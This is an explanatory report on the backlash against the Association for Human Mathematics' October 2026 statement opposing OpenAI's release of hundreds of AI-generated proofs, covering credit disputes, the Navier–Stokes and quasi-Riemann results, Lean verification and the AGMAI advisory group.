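# The Backlash Against the Association for Human Mathematics' Statement on OpenAI's Results

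## Mathematicians and AI companies before October 2026

The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM) is a group of mathematicians that opposes working with AI companies. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, released hundreds of AI-generated mathematical results. The next day AHM published a statement that rejected the claim that the release advanced mathematics and urged mathematicians to stop working with the company. The backlash against the statement came from critics on social media, a column on the website PJ Media, and some mathematicians. Mathematicians' criticism of OpenAI is separate and began earlier. It grew over the summer of 2026, as AI models solved problems that had occupied specialists for decades and companies announced the solutions in ways that many in the field thought careless or unfair.

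### Open problems, proofs and Lean

A proof is an argument that starts from axioms, the statements mathematicians accept without proof, and reaches its conclusion by steps that each follow from the earlier ones. An open problem is a precise mathematical question that nobody has settled with a proof. A few carry prizes. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute, an American foundation, named seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered $1 million for each.

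Checking a proof has traditionally meant reading it, which can be slow. The Russian mathematician Grigori Perelman posted a proof of one of the seven, the Poincaré conjecture, in 2002 and 2003. *7道百萬數學題 AI宣稱攻下2道半* (陳, 2026) recounts that several teams spent years going through it before the institute awarded Perelman the prize in 2010, which he turned down.

Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A person or an AI model writes the definitions, the statement of the theorem and every step of the argument, including steps that people would normally skip as obvious. A program then checks each step against the rules of logic. If the whole file passes, the formal statement follows from the axioms, and readers don't have to trust the author's skill to know that it does.

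Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* points out that people must still confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians set out to prove. Suppose a problem concerns a fluid under a force that varies smoothly, but the Lean file accidentally omits the smoothness requirement. Lean will accept a correct proof of the easier statement, even though the original problem remains open.

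A Lean check also doesn't show which idea made a proof work or who had that idea first. Olga Holtz, a mathematician at Berkeley and the Technical University of Berlin, wrote in a September post that a check in Lean "cannot, by itself, settle scientific credit". *No. 025*, an issue of a newsletter on AI in science, quotes the post (Torres, 2026). Most of the quarrels of 2026 were about credit and understanding, and very few were about whether a proof was correct.

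### The Leiden Declaration and the ten results of August

AI results in mathematics were already frequent by the summer. Smithsonian Magazine lists two from earlier in the year. An unreleased OpenAI model solved a 1946 problem from the large collection left by Paul Erdős. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at OpenAI's rival Anthropic, used an Anthropic model to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim about polynomials.

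In June 2026 mathematicians issued the Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics, which the International Mathematical Union endorsed. In Science Media Centre Spain's *OpenAI announces the results of ten mathematical research problems*, Javier Aramayona, director of the Institute of Mathematical Sciences in Madrid, described the declaration as a proposal for shared standards in the use of AI tools. He expected the combination of formal checking and AI to let mathematicians attempt more ambitious problems. He also thought the profession had to work out how to evaluate AI-assisted results, whom to credit for them and how to train students.

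At the start of August, OpenAI announced ten new results, ranging from geometry to cryptography, from an internal version of Astra, its next large language model. In the announcement, the company referred to the declaration and expressed "deep respect and understanding" for people worried about AI's effect on the field, including the signatories. It also said that attribution must honestly reflect how each result came about. OpenAI put the computing cost of the solutions at about $2,000. Senén Barro Ameneiro, who directs a research centre at the University of Santiago de Compostela, told Science Media Centre Spain that everything suggested the solutions were correct. He criticised the cost figure for leaving out failed attempts, comparing this to a lottery winner mentioning only the cost of the winning ticket.

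Within days, specialists had gone through the nearly 250-page paper, and some were angry. Experts told Howlett, for *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* in *Scientific American*, that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly. One concerned sphere packing, the question of how tightly equal balls can fill a space, in this case one of 1,000 dimensions or more. OpenAI's paper improved the best estimate, but its proof depended on an argument that Steven Miller, of Yeshiva University, had published with a collaborator in 2016, and the paper presented that argument as new. Miller accused the company of in effect plagiarising his research, and said that its treatment of earlier work looked systematic and pointed to "research misconduct".

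The other result answered a question in group theory, the study of sets whose members combine according to fixed rules. Mathematicians had long wondered whether every group is sofic, which roughly means that simpler groups can approximate it faithfully. OpenAI's paper showed that at least one group is not. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, was stunned until he and colleagues traced the key step to ideas from two papers, published in 2016 and 2019, that Andreas Thom of the Dresden University of Technology had co-authored. Thom called the new argument "creative and at the same time elementary".

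OpenAI's first press release had said that the ten problems had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. The two earlier papers made that hard to defend for soficity, and Howlett reports that the company changed the wording. Fournier-Facio blamed the publicity operation and thought OpenAI's own mathematicians had done their best to attribute the ideas in the paper. Miller thought the company was deliberately overriding other people's work, which is much harder to show than a missing citation. Anyone can find the argument in the 2016 paper, but the omission alone does not establish intent, because a model could produce the same result by recombining what it had learned from the literature, without its operators noticing.

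### The Navier–Stokes dispute

A month later the argument over credit reached one of the Millennium Prize Problems. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid moves. For a fluid of constant density they are

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f,  ∇·u = 0,

where u is the velocity at each point, p the pressure, ν the viscosity (the fluid's internal friction) and f any outside force, such as gravity or a propeller. The left side of the first equation is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid, and the right side adds up what pushes it. The second equation says that the fluid does not compress. With ν set to zero, these become the Euler equations.

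The open question was whether a flow that starts out smooth always stays smooth, or whether its speed can grow without limit in a finite time (a singularity, or "blowup"). The Clay Institute's official description lists four statements, and a proof of any one would settle the prize problem. In A and B, every flow that starts out smooth stays smooth forever if no outside force acts on it. In C and D, some smooth starting flow breaks down under some smooth force. A proof of C would therefore win the prize without showing whether flows with no outside force stay smooth.

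Diego Córdoba, in Madrid, and his former student Luis Martínez-Zoroa had pioneered the approach of using a force to produce a blowup. They stack infinitely many layers of flow, none of which blows up on its own. Terence Tao, a Fields medallist at the University of California, Los Angeles, who comments on new mathematics online, explained that the larger, slower layers amplify the small, rapidly varying ones, which become dominant just before the next round of amplification (Tao 2026). By 2023 the pair had produced a blowup in a version of the Euler equations. But the combined force needed for all the layers was too rough for the prize problem, and the missing step was to keep it smooth.

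Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, took that step for Euler with a great deal of help from AI models, including OpenAI's. They had a proof that passed Lean on 22 August. Quanta Magazine reports that Buckmaster called the first version "the most horrendous I have ever read". The two spent the following weeks trying to understand it and make it readable. They released it unfinished, just before midnight on 7 September, because word of their progress had reached OpenAI. Buckmaster apologised for the state of one of the papers, which he called "AI slop".

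About twelve hours later OpenAI announced the Navier–Stokes result itself. OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* states in its abstract that, for every positive viscosity, some flow starts from rest and reaches unbounded speed in finite time while its kinetic energy stays bounded. The flow is a vortex that spirals inward and stretches as it shrinks. Inside it, the terms of the equation become enormous but cancel so precisely that the remaining force is smooth. The result proves both C and D.

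According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company heard rumours on 1 September that two of the Millennium problems had been solved, and set a new internal model to work on all the open ones. Agents, copies of the model that can run code and exchange messages, worked in groups on different versions of each problem. Nearly 100 of them spent about 50 hours on the Euler equations and found a blowup with no outside force. OpenAI then moved agents to Navier–Stokes. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents working at once, and produced the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. Writing and checking it in Lean took another 17 hours. OpenAI staff steered the search, passing the most useful findings between groups. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that executives put the cost in the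 "millions of dollars".

Buckmaster complained about how this happened. He wrote that OpenAI had sent its first prompt on the problem only after hearing about his work with Alpöge, and had then followed the same unusual route through a smooth force. The pair had been putting their drafts into Codex, an OpenAI tool, and he said he asked the company whether it had trained its model on those sessions and got no answer. Torres reports that the statement also described a call on 6 September with Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI. Buckmaster said that Bubeck proposed he write up the Navier–Stokes result alone, and that Bubeck called it "so annoying" that Alpöge worked at Anthropic. Buckmaster added that he did not know whether OpenAI had used the pair's data and that he was not accusing anyone.

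OpenAI did not dispute that the rumour came first. It said it had contacted the pair to offer a joint announcement recognising their priority, because it believed they had also solved Navier–Stokes, and it acknowledged their priority on the forced Euler result. Bubeck told reporters that the company had not used the pair's prompts or proofs to prompt its models, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. OpenAI's denial about training data was narrower. It wrote that nobody had accessed specific user data to solve the problem, but that it could not rule out that "de-identified data" from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, though it thought this unlikely.

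Some of the resemblance between the two approaches can be explained without a leak. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had published their method, and OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet. The agents' Euler proof also dealt with the unforced equations, which Alpöge and Buckmaster had not yet solved. The pair's drafts may still have improved the model slightly during training, but outsiders cannot test that. Thom had a similar suspicion about the August result. Torres passes on a report that Thom and Gábor Kun believed Astra had absorbed their ChatGPT conversations about soficity, but this is a third-hand account of their belief and offers no evidence that it happened.

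The dispute did not lead mathematicians to dismiss the theorem. Charles Fefferman, the Princeton mathematician who wrote the official problem description, told Quanta Magazine that he was thrilled, and called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) called the solution a milestone in the history of mathematics, and raised questions about authorship, credit and access to research tools. Brumfiel's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that two weeks after the announcement, mathematicians were saying they had learned little from the solution.

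As of early December 2026, the forced problem is solved and the prize is undecided. In September the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) said that the problem "has apparently been settled" and that evaluation would be deliberately unhurried. In November the institute listed Navier–Stokes as "Active", separately from the problems marked "Unsolved", according to 科学なるほど新聞's *ミレニアム懸賞問題（1問100万ドルがかかった、数学の7つの難問）とは？* (2026), an entry in a Japanese science glossary. The prize rules require formal publication, then at least two years in which mathematicians come to accept the solution. OpenAI has said it will not claim the money. On 4 December the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) conceded that the rules predate modern formal checking but kept their principles of correctness and "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding". A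 Lean file can establish correctness quickly, but broad acceptance depends on people working through the proof.

陳 reports that some critics had objected that a specially designed force exploited a loophole in the question. Alpöge and Buckmaster answered that objection on 20 November with a proof that blowup also occurs with no force. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) describes their strategy. A computer builds an approximate solution that repeats its own shape at ever smaller scales, and a rigorous argument then shows that an exact solution lies nearby. The proof comes with a Lean formalization. Tao considered Alpöge and Buckmaster's paper technically readable but still in need of a professional write-up, and 陳 noted on 29 November that the pair had not yet made the key computations public.

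### The Fields medallists' declaration

On 11 September, three days after OpenAI's announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published a declaration titled "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics". The signatories ranged from Pierre Deligne, who won in 1978, to Yu Deng, who had won that July. Tim Gowers, another medallist, refused to sign. Tao (2026) reproduced the text on his blog and regretted that the group had not consulted as widely as the drafters of the Leiden Declaration had. The medallists had thought the matter too urgent to wait.

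The medallists argued that a solution to a famous problem used to be a reliable sign that somebody had understood something new. Other mathematicians would then study the method, simplify it over years of talks and discussions, and eventually put it in a textbook that a student could follow. The medallists called problem-solving a "tool and proxy" for that understanding. In their view, an AI company that treats problems as a benchmark can produce the answer without the understanding, so a solution is no longer a reliable sign of it. They feared that the mass production of true-or-false verdicts "could destroy fertile ground" for new ideas.

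They also objected that companies announced solutions before anyone had written them up properly, isolated the new methods or cited the earlier work, which raised questions of plagiarism. They had fresh examples in the August results and the September dispute, though the declaration named no company. The medallists did not call for a boycott. They wrote that AI could enhance and accelerate genuine mathematical study, and that the outcome would depend largely on the people who control the technology.

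Some signatories had welcomed AI. Tao had appeared in an OpenAI promotional video a few months earlier. Howlett reports in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion of their discipline* that Tao now had mixed feelings about what he called "that infamous advertisement" and thought the situation had become much worse. By 22 September, nearly 8,000 mathematicians had endorsed the declaration.

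AHM began in the same week. According to Howlett, its founders, many of them leading mathematicians, had been preparing the launch since before the Navier–Stokes news. Naomi Sweeting, an assistant professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told him there had for some time been a growing feeling that the relationship between mathematics and AI companies was "both harmful and short-sighted". Opposition before October also included a letter against the Mathathon at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech).

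### AGMAI

Other mathematicians chose to talk to the companies. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) announced itself on 21 September. Its nine mathematicians advise on how AI laboratories should handle mathematical results. One of them, Martin Hairer, a professor at EPFL in Lausanne and at Imperial College London, had signed the medallists' declaration ten days earlier.

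The idea came from OpenAI, or at least from its reaction to that declaration. Hairer (2026) acknowledges this in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, while arguing that the group is "genuinely independent" of OpenAI and every other laboratory. He wrote that OpenAI had not been the first to contact all of the members, which implies that it did approach some of them. Only the nine members take part in their discussions, and they are unpaid. The Institute for Advanced Study (IAS) in Princeton provides their technical, legal and communications support. Apart from what he called the obvious confidentiality requirements, they have signed nothing that limits what they say in public or whom they consult.

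These are good reasons to think that OpenAI does not control what the group recommends. But the group has no power over OpenAI, as Hairer acknowledged. He wrote that the laboratories could ignore its advice and would certainly try to spin it. The nine were not a representative sample of mathematicians. He had joined because the companies had asked, belatedly, how to do better, and he thought that mathematicians who refused to answer would be in a weak position to complain afterwards. A refusal would also let OpenAI portray them as "out of touch luddites". When he wrote this, the group had not yet decided what to recommend and was inviting suggestions. It later issued an advisory statement.

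Jérôme Buzzi, replying under Hairer's post the next day, doubted that a lack of advice was the problem. He wrote that the companies could easily have hired academic mathematicians to help them meet academic standards if they had been at all interested. He thought mathematicians would do better to organise among themselves and work out what the new tools meant for them.

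## OpenAI's release and the AHM statement, 6 and 7 October

The results OpenAI released in October came from the same internal model that had solved Navier–Stokes. On 21 September, OpenAI announced in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that it had begun training this model on 28 August and that the model had since resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems. It gave no details of the proofs. AGMAI, the advisory group of nine mathematicians, first considered how OpenAI should release them. The group asked mathematicians for their views, received over 600 replies and published its recommendations on 29 September. A week later, OpenAI put the manuscripts on the code-hosting site GitHub.

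### What OpenAI published

Reports of the release's size vary because some counted papers and others counted problems. The repository held 722 papers, which OpenAI sorted into 372 groups, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Each group covers one problem or a few related ones. For example, *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue on the computer scientist Lance Fortnow's website, lists one group that contains a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about how closely computers can approximate the best answers to hard problems. The group also has separate papers on particular cases, such as splitting a network in two so that as many links as possible run between the halves.

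AHM's "over 700 files" is therefore a count of papers. *'Breathtaking', 'devastating'* (2026), a New York Times report carried by The Straits Times, gave a rounded count of groups, more than 350. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) gave 377 results on 19 October. OpenAI had changed the repository by then, which may explain the small difference.

The papers cover most areas of mathematics, including number theory and algebraic geometry, and extend into computer science. Fortnow's site lists 40 groups in theoretical computer science and 37 in combinatorics, the study of finite arrangements. The title of one combinatorics paper states that five colours are not enough to colour every point of a plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart share a colour. TechSpot reports advances related to three of the five Millennium Prize Problems that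 remained after Navier–Stokes, though OpenAI had not solved any of the three.

OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), an analysis published four days after the release, reported that OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. That makes about 235 full solutions, or roughly 6% of the problems attempted. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reported that for most results, OpenAI gave a single prompt to a single AI agent. The average result took as much computing power as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the most expensive version of the company's chatbot. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimated the cost at $100 to $1,000 per result. The Navier–Stokes proof had needed thousands of agents and millions of dollars.

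About 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof. OpenAI said it would add more, and warned in the repository's introduction that some of the results without one "could have issues". Some of them did, and by 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. Leech and colleagues considered repairs on that scale normal for new mathematics. They also noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

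Some of the papers also depend on one another. A 62-page paper is about a version of Hilbert's tenth problem, the question of whether an algorithm can tell, for every polynomial equation, if it has a solution in fractions. Its proof uses two other new results from the release, so a reader would have to check three papers to be sure of it.

OpenAI said in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the announcement that accompanied the repository, that it wanted the results to "push the frontier of human knowledge" and make further progress possible. It promised to pay for workshops, conferences and special programmes on the major results. Mathematicians could read the proofs but could not yet question the model that had produced them. OpenAI said it was working to release the model, and gave this as its reason for continuing to test internal models on mathematics.

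### The quasi-Riemann hypothesis

The result that drew the most attention concerns prime numbers, the whole numbers above 1 that only 1 and themselves divide. Primes become rarer as numbers grow, and mathematicians have good formulas for roughly how many there are below any number x. They have much more trouble proving how far the true count can stray from the formula. The answer depends on the Riemann zeta function, which for a complex number s with real part above 1 is

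ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

The function extends in a standard way to every other complex number except s = 1. Its zeros are the values of s at which ζ(s) = 0. Some are easy to find, at −2, −4, −6 and so on. All the others lie in the "critical strip", where the real part of s is between 0 and 1. The Riemann hypothesis, still open in October, is that these zeros all lie on the line down the middle of the strip, where the real part is 1/2.

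An exact formula connects these zeros to the primes. Let ψ(x) be a weighted count of the primes and their powers up to x, in which each power of a prime p counts as log p. Then

ψ(x) = x − Σ x^ρ/ρ − (small terms),

where the sum runs over the zeros ρ in the strip. The main estimate is x, and each zero adds an error. A zero with real part β contributes an error whose size grows like x^β, so zeros near the right-hand edge of the strip, where β is close to 1, could throw the count off badly. Before October, mathematicians could rule out zeros only in a sliver along the edge, and the sliver gets narrower higher up the strip. They could not exclude the possibility of zeros with real parts as close to 1 as one likes.

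OpenAI's 199-page paper, dated 30 September, proves that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The zeros in the strip are symmetric about the middle line, so none of them has real part below 1/8 either, which leaves a quarter of the strip free of zeros. Mathematicians call such a theorem a "quasi-Riemann hypothesis" because it excludes zeros from a strip of fixed width without showing that they all lie on the middle line.

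Under the new theorem, the number of primes below x differs from the prediction by at most about x^(7/8), ignoring smaller factors. There are about 5 × 10^77 primes below 10^80. The theorem limits the error there to roughly 10^70, while the full Riemann hypothesis would limit it to roughly 10^40. The main theorem also covers every Dirichlet L-function. Mathematicians use these relatives of the zeta function to count primes of a particular kind, such as those ending in 7.

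Frank Calegari, a number theorist at the University of Chicago, described the theorem as an intermediate result that "no one ever imagined would be proved without also getting RH", the full Riemann hypothesis. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University wrote on X that for a human author it would be "an instant Fields Medal, no questions asked". Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University told Quanta Magazine that most consequences of the full hypothesis already follow from the weaker statement.

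The method also surprised mathematicians, who had long expected that a proof would need new concepts. Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology called this one "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". Some of those ideas came from Dunn and Radziwiłł. Georgia Tech's *Dunn’s Research Contributes to OpenAI’s Proof of the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis* highlighted Dunn's contribution. The result was also unusual within the release. OpenAI said that it had not come from the standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues inferred that it took far more than three hours of computing.

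The theorem for the zeta function has a Lean proof. Leech and colleagues noted that its formal statement is only nine lines long and uses the definition of the zeta function from Lean's standard mathematical library, which leaves little room for it to differ from the intended statement. Number theorists, including Radziwiłł and Dunn, worked through the argument, and by 19 October Quanta Magazine was reporting that human experts had unpacked it.

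Other researchers were using the theorem before the end of the month. *Improved zero-free half-planes for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (2026) moved the boundary left of 7/8, with help from an OpenAI model and with its own Lean proofs. Cetin Hakimoglu-Brown used the theorem more cautiously in *A conditional bound Λ≤0.13963 for the de Bruijn–Newman constant* (2026). The constant Λ is zero or less exactly when the Riemann hypothesis is true, and the best established upper limit was 0.2. Hakimoglu-Brown lowered this to 0.13963 by assuming OpenAI's theorem. The paper states that its author had not examined the proof or the formalization, and it presents the new limit as conditional so that the result would remain valid even if OpenAI's proof turned out to be wrong.

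### AGMAI's advice and what OpenAI did with it

OpenAI said that it had drawn on AGMAI's advice, and AHM accused the company of ignoring it. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) begins with a paragraph about AI laboratories that try advanced mathematical problems on models that outsiders cannot use: "we ask them to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on proprietary models". But the group also said in that paragraph that it had written its recommendations for a world in which the laboratories were already doing this. The rest of the document is about how they should publish what they find.

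Its first principle is that laboratories with significant results should release them responsibly and as soon as possible. The group recommended the usual route of a preprint, peer review and talks for papers that some mathematician fully understands. For papers that nobody yet understands, it set out a list of requirements. The table compares the main requirements with what OpenAI did.

| AGMAI's request to AI laboratories | OpenAI's action by 6 October |
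|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models | Declined, and said that such testing was important |
| Release significant results as soon as possible | Published 15 days after announcing that it had more than 100 |
| Use a scholarly repository that no AI laboratory controls | Used its own GitHub repository, with rules for revisions and citations, and said it was exploring alternatives |
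| For every result, publish the prompts, a summary of the model's reasoning, the time and the cost | Published prompts and reasoning summaries for ten results, and estimates of computing |
| Formalize proofs as far as possible | Supplied complete Lean proofs for about 42% of the results |
| Report how many comparable problems the model failed to solve | Published figures on the roughly 4,000 problems attempted |
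| Pay for work on human understanding, and let independent nonprofits choose the projects | Promised to fund workshops and conferences, with details to follow |

AGMAI also wanted laboratories to search the literature for related ideas, cite them even if the model had found them independently, and have a model rewrite each proof in the style of an ordinary paper. OpenAI committed to better citations and exposition "for future releases", which suggests it knew these papers fell short.

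OpenAI followed much of the advice on publication, some of it only in part, but rejected AGMAI's request to stop testing. The quasi-Riemann paper is dated the day after that request, and others are dated 6 and 7 October. The model may have found the proofs earlier, so the dates do not show how much testing OpenAI did after the request.

### The AHM statement

The association, then only a few weeks old, responded on 7 October with a statement of about 200 words (AHM, 2026). In it, the association says it aims to return to "a vision of science that centers human understanding". Its Communications Working Group signed the statement without listing names or giving a membership figure, so a reader cannot tell from the statement how many mathematicians "we" referred to.

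AHM began its statement by describing OpenAI as a defendant in lawsuits over "illegal plagiarism, copyright infringement, and trademark dilution", and only then mentioned the mathematics. Authors and news publishers were suing OpenAI over copyright at the time, but plagiarism is mainly an offence against scholarly norms, and courts do not usually treat it as a separate legal claim. AHM named no case and connected none to the October manuscripts. The lawsuits may be a reason to distrust the company in general, but they have no bearing on whether its proofs are correct or properly cited. The missing citations in OpenAI's August paper would have been a much stronger opening.

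The next paragraph starts, "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." This seems right in the narrow sense. OpenAI chose to run its model on the problems, and AGMAI, the one group of mathematicians formally advising the company, had asked it to stop. But mathematicians had asked for something close to the October release. Once OpenAI revealed that it had the results, AGMAI wanted them published quickly, and what it called a clear plurality of respondents to its survey supported its recommendations.

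AHM's sentence also does not explain why it should matter whether anyone asked. Mathematicians publish open problems for others to solve, and solvers do not normally need an invitation. Some critics later read the sentence as a claim that the problems belonged to mathematicians and that outsiders needed their permission. The phrase "our subject", in the statement's next paragraph, made that reading easier. But AHM did not write that, and the sentence can equally be read as a complaint that OpenAI had presented something mathematicians had not wanted as a service to them.

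AHM then turned to AGMAI, "from whom OpenAI has claimed to derive its legitimacy". This is AHM's interpretation, as OpenAI did not use the word "legitimacy". OpenAI had written that it consulted the group and drew on its advice about how to release the results. But it mentioned AGMAI in the second paragraph of its announcement without saying there that the group had asked it to stop the testing that produced the results. Someone who read only the announcement could easily have thought that AGMAI approved of the whole project.

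AHM correctly reported that AGMAI had opened with a request to stop testing. It went too far in calling this the "central premise" of AGMAI's position, because AGMAI gave nearly all its space to advice for laboratories that continued testing. AHM's claim that OpenAI ignored the request was also not quite accurate. OpenAI continued testing, but it answered the request indirectly by saying that testing internal models was important.

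AHM concluded from this that OpenAI had shown "total disregard for the norms of scientific research". According to AGMAI's account of those norms, authors should understand the argument of their paper, check it themselves, take full responsibility for it, and explain important work in talks. The October release was a serious departure by this standard, because OpenAI published hundreds of papers expecting other people to do much of the work of understanding them. But "total" is hard to defend, because OpenAI had supplied Lean proofs, reported how many problems the model had attempted, and set up a procedure for corrections, which it was already using within days.

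In the statement's broadest claim, AHM rejected "OpenAI's assertion that this release advances our subject" on the grounds that mathematicians have "a particular vision of progress", shaped by history and the field's concerns. The statement did not explain this vision beyond appealing to human understanding in its last sentence. The Fields medallists had made a similar argument in September at much greater length.

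AHM's statement did not discuss any of the results individually. Its phrase "purporting to contain solutions" expressed doubt about them, but the statement identified no error, and the group had had only a day to look for one. AHM's rejection does not depend on errors, since a correct proof that nobody understands would also fail its test. The quasi-Riemann theorem is hard to reject on these grounds, because by 19 October number theorists had understood the proof and two papers had started from its conclusion. AHM's doubt was easier to maintain about the hundreds of results that few people had read.

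In the same sentence, AHM asked mathematicians and the public to be sceptical of "the value of this publication model". This request is more modest, because a person can dislike how OpenAI published the results and still think that some of them advance mathematics.

AHM then called the publication of over 700 files at once "a demonstration of power" rather than of scholarship. The number is accurate, and the complaint has some force, since one company with a private model had produced in weeks more than specialists could read in months, and had chosen the day they would have to start. AGMAI had also strongly recommended that laboratories not use mathematical results to market their models. But it had foreseen that many results might be published together and, rather than object, had asked for an additional document covering all of them. Holding papers back to give readers time would have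 conflicted with its advice to publish as soon as possible.

Finally, AHM urged mathematicians "to discontinue their work with OpenAI" but did not define that work. The appeal clearly covers employment and paid consulting, but it is less clear whether it covers using ChatGPT, checking the October proofs or giving the company unpaid advice. On a strict reading, it would apply to AGMAI, whose authority AHM had just invoked and whose members were advising OpenAI on the release. AHM did not ask mathematicians to give up AI, nor did it ask OpenAI to withdraw the manuscripts.

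Terence Tao reposted the text as a guest post on his blog the same day, under the title *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (Association for Human Mathematics, 2026). He noted that he had used AI to convert it from another file format, but did not say whether he agreed with it. Tao had signed the Fields medallists' declaration, but it did not call for a boycott, so neither his signature nor the repost shows that he supported AHM's appeal.

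## Criticism from outside mathematics, 7 and 8 October

The first attacks on the AHM statement came within about a day, mostly from people outside mathematics. Brett Hall, a podcaster on science and philosophy, asked readers to imagine oncologists saying that they had not asked for AI research. Andreas Kirsch, a machine-learning researcher, linked to Terence Tao's repost of the statement and accused AHM of protecting a guild. On 8 October PJ Media, a conservative American website, published Scott Pinsker's column *Rage Against the Machine* (2026), whose headline continued "Mathematicians Declare War on AI — While Taxpayers Foot the Bill!"

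Much of the ridicule was about the sentence "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, wrote in a 9 October update to his blog post *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that people on social media had "widely mocked" it.

### The size of the backlash

Aaronson gave no number, and the documented critics from those two days, Hall, Kirsch and Pinsker, are too few to show what people outside mathematics generally thought of AHM. Digg, a website that collects popular posts, displays view counts for social media posts, but these are only a rough guide because they rise whenever a post appears on a screen, whether the viewer agrees, disagrees or scrolls past. Tao's repost also drew comments, several of them anonymous, but their number is no better a guide to how many readers sided with AHM.

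Some coverage from that month could be mistaken for part of the backlash against the statement. In the headline of Euronews' *After AI maths backlash, OpenAI pledges $5m to math foundation* (2026), "backlash" refers to mathematicians' anger at OpenAI. The Japanese business site ビジネス+IT reported on the AHM statement in *「OpenAIとの協力を停止せよ」人間中心とAI共存で数学界対立*, but its headline describes a split among mathematicians between those who want to keep people at the centre and those who want to coexist with AI.

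The economist Joshua Gans, in *OpenAI drops a bomb on maths* (2026), called 6 October "probably the biggest day of scientific advancement in history" and expected nearly every knowledge worker to face the same disruption as mathematicians over the next year or so. Someone could agree with both claims and still think AHM was right about how OpenAI had behaved.

Two other outsiders had criticised mathematicians before the release, in response to the Fields medallists' declaration. On 12 September the economist Tyler Cowen published *The mathematicians rebel against AI* (2026), and the computational biologist Lior Pachter published *Align AI and Mathematics—to Something Else* (2026). Their arguments help in judging the guild charge but belong to an earlier dispute.

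### The comparison with medicine

Hall's comparison is a good reply to the sentence about asking. Cancer patients don't care who requested a treatment, and an oncologist who turned one down because outsiders had found it would be putting professional pride ahead of patients. If mathematics is similar, the value of a proof doesn't depend on whether mathematicians asked for it.

It is less clear that a proof resembles a cure. A drug can save a patient even when neither the patient nor the doctors know how it works. Surgeons have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s, and researchers are still working out exactly how they act. Nobody needs a proof in pure mathematics the way a patient needs a drug. A proof establishes that a statement is true, and it may also show a reader why. AHM cares mainly about understanding why, and on 7 October hardly anyone had understood any of the new proofs.

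The practical benefits were also a long way off. Aaronson wrote that he knew of no direct practical implications of any of the results. One of his examples was a new algorithm for the Fourier transform, the calculation that splits a signal into its frequencies. MRI scanners use it to turn their measurements into pictures, so a faster method sounds like something a hospital could use. For a signal of n samples, the usual fast method takes a number of steps proportional to

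n log n.

OpenAI's method takes a number proportional to

n (log n)^0.9999999999999,

Aaronson gave the new exponent "give or take some 9's". For a signal of a trillion samples, log₂ n is about 40, and the change in the exponent saves less than a billionth of the work, even if each step of the new method takes no longer than a step of the old one. Theorists care about the result because it breaks a barrier that had stood since the 1960s, but the saving is too small for a radiologist to notice.

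Aaronson nevertheless thought that anyone who harped on the lack of applications had misunderstood how mathematics progresses. He had no doubt that if the relevant mathematicians understood the ideas in all 372 papers, as he called them, they would do new things with those ideas, some of which would be useful. András Juhász, a mathematician at Oxford, said in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that people developed large parts of mathematics because they found the subject beautiful and its questions challenging, and that many of the results later turned out to have applications.

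This suggests that Hall's argument would be stronger if it compared the October results to basic research in biology, which might or might not lead to a cure in several decades, rather than to a cure itself. Oncologists who dismissed basic research because they hadn't asked for it would still look foolish. But the new comparison also supports AHM a little, because in Aaronson's account the benefits come after people have understood the ideas. He called this another reason to keep human understanding at the centre of mathematics, unless people were happy to let AI models understand and apply the ideas as well.

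Some theorems, though, are useful before people understand their proofs. Cetin Hakimoglu-Brown assumed the quasi-Riemann theorem to derive a conditional bound, without examining how OpenAI's model had proved it. A mathematician who trusts the Lean check can use the theorem in the same way with more confidence. In this respect a theorem does resemble a drug that works for unknown reasons, and AHM would be mistaken to say that a proof nobody understands has no value to the field.

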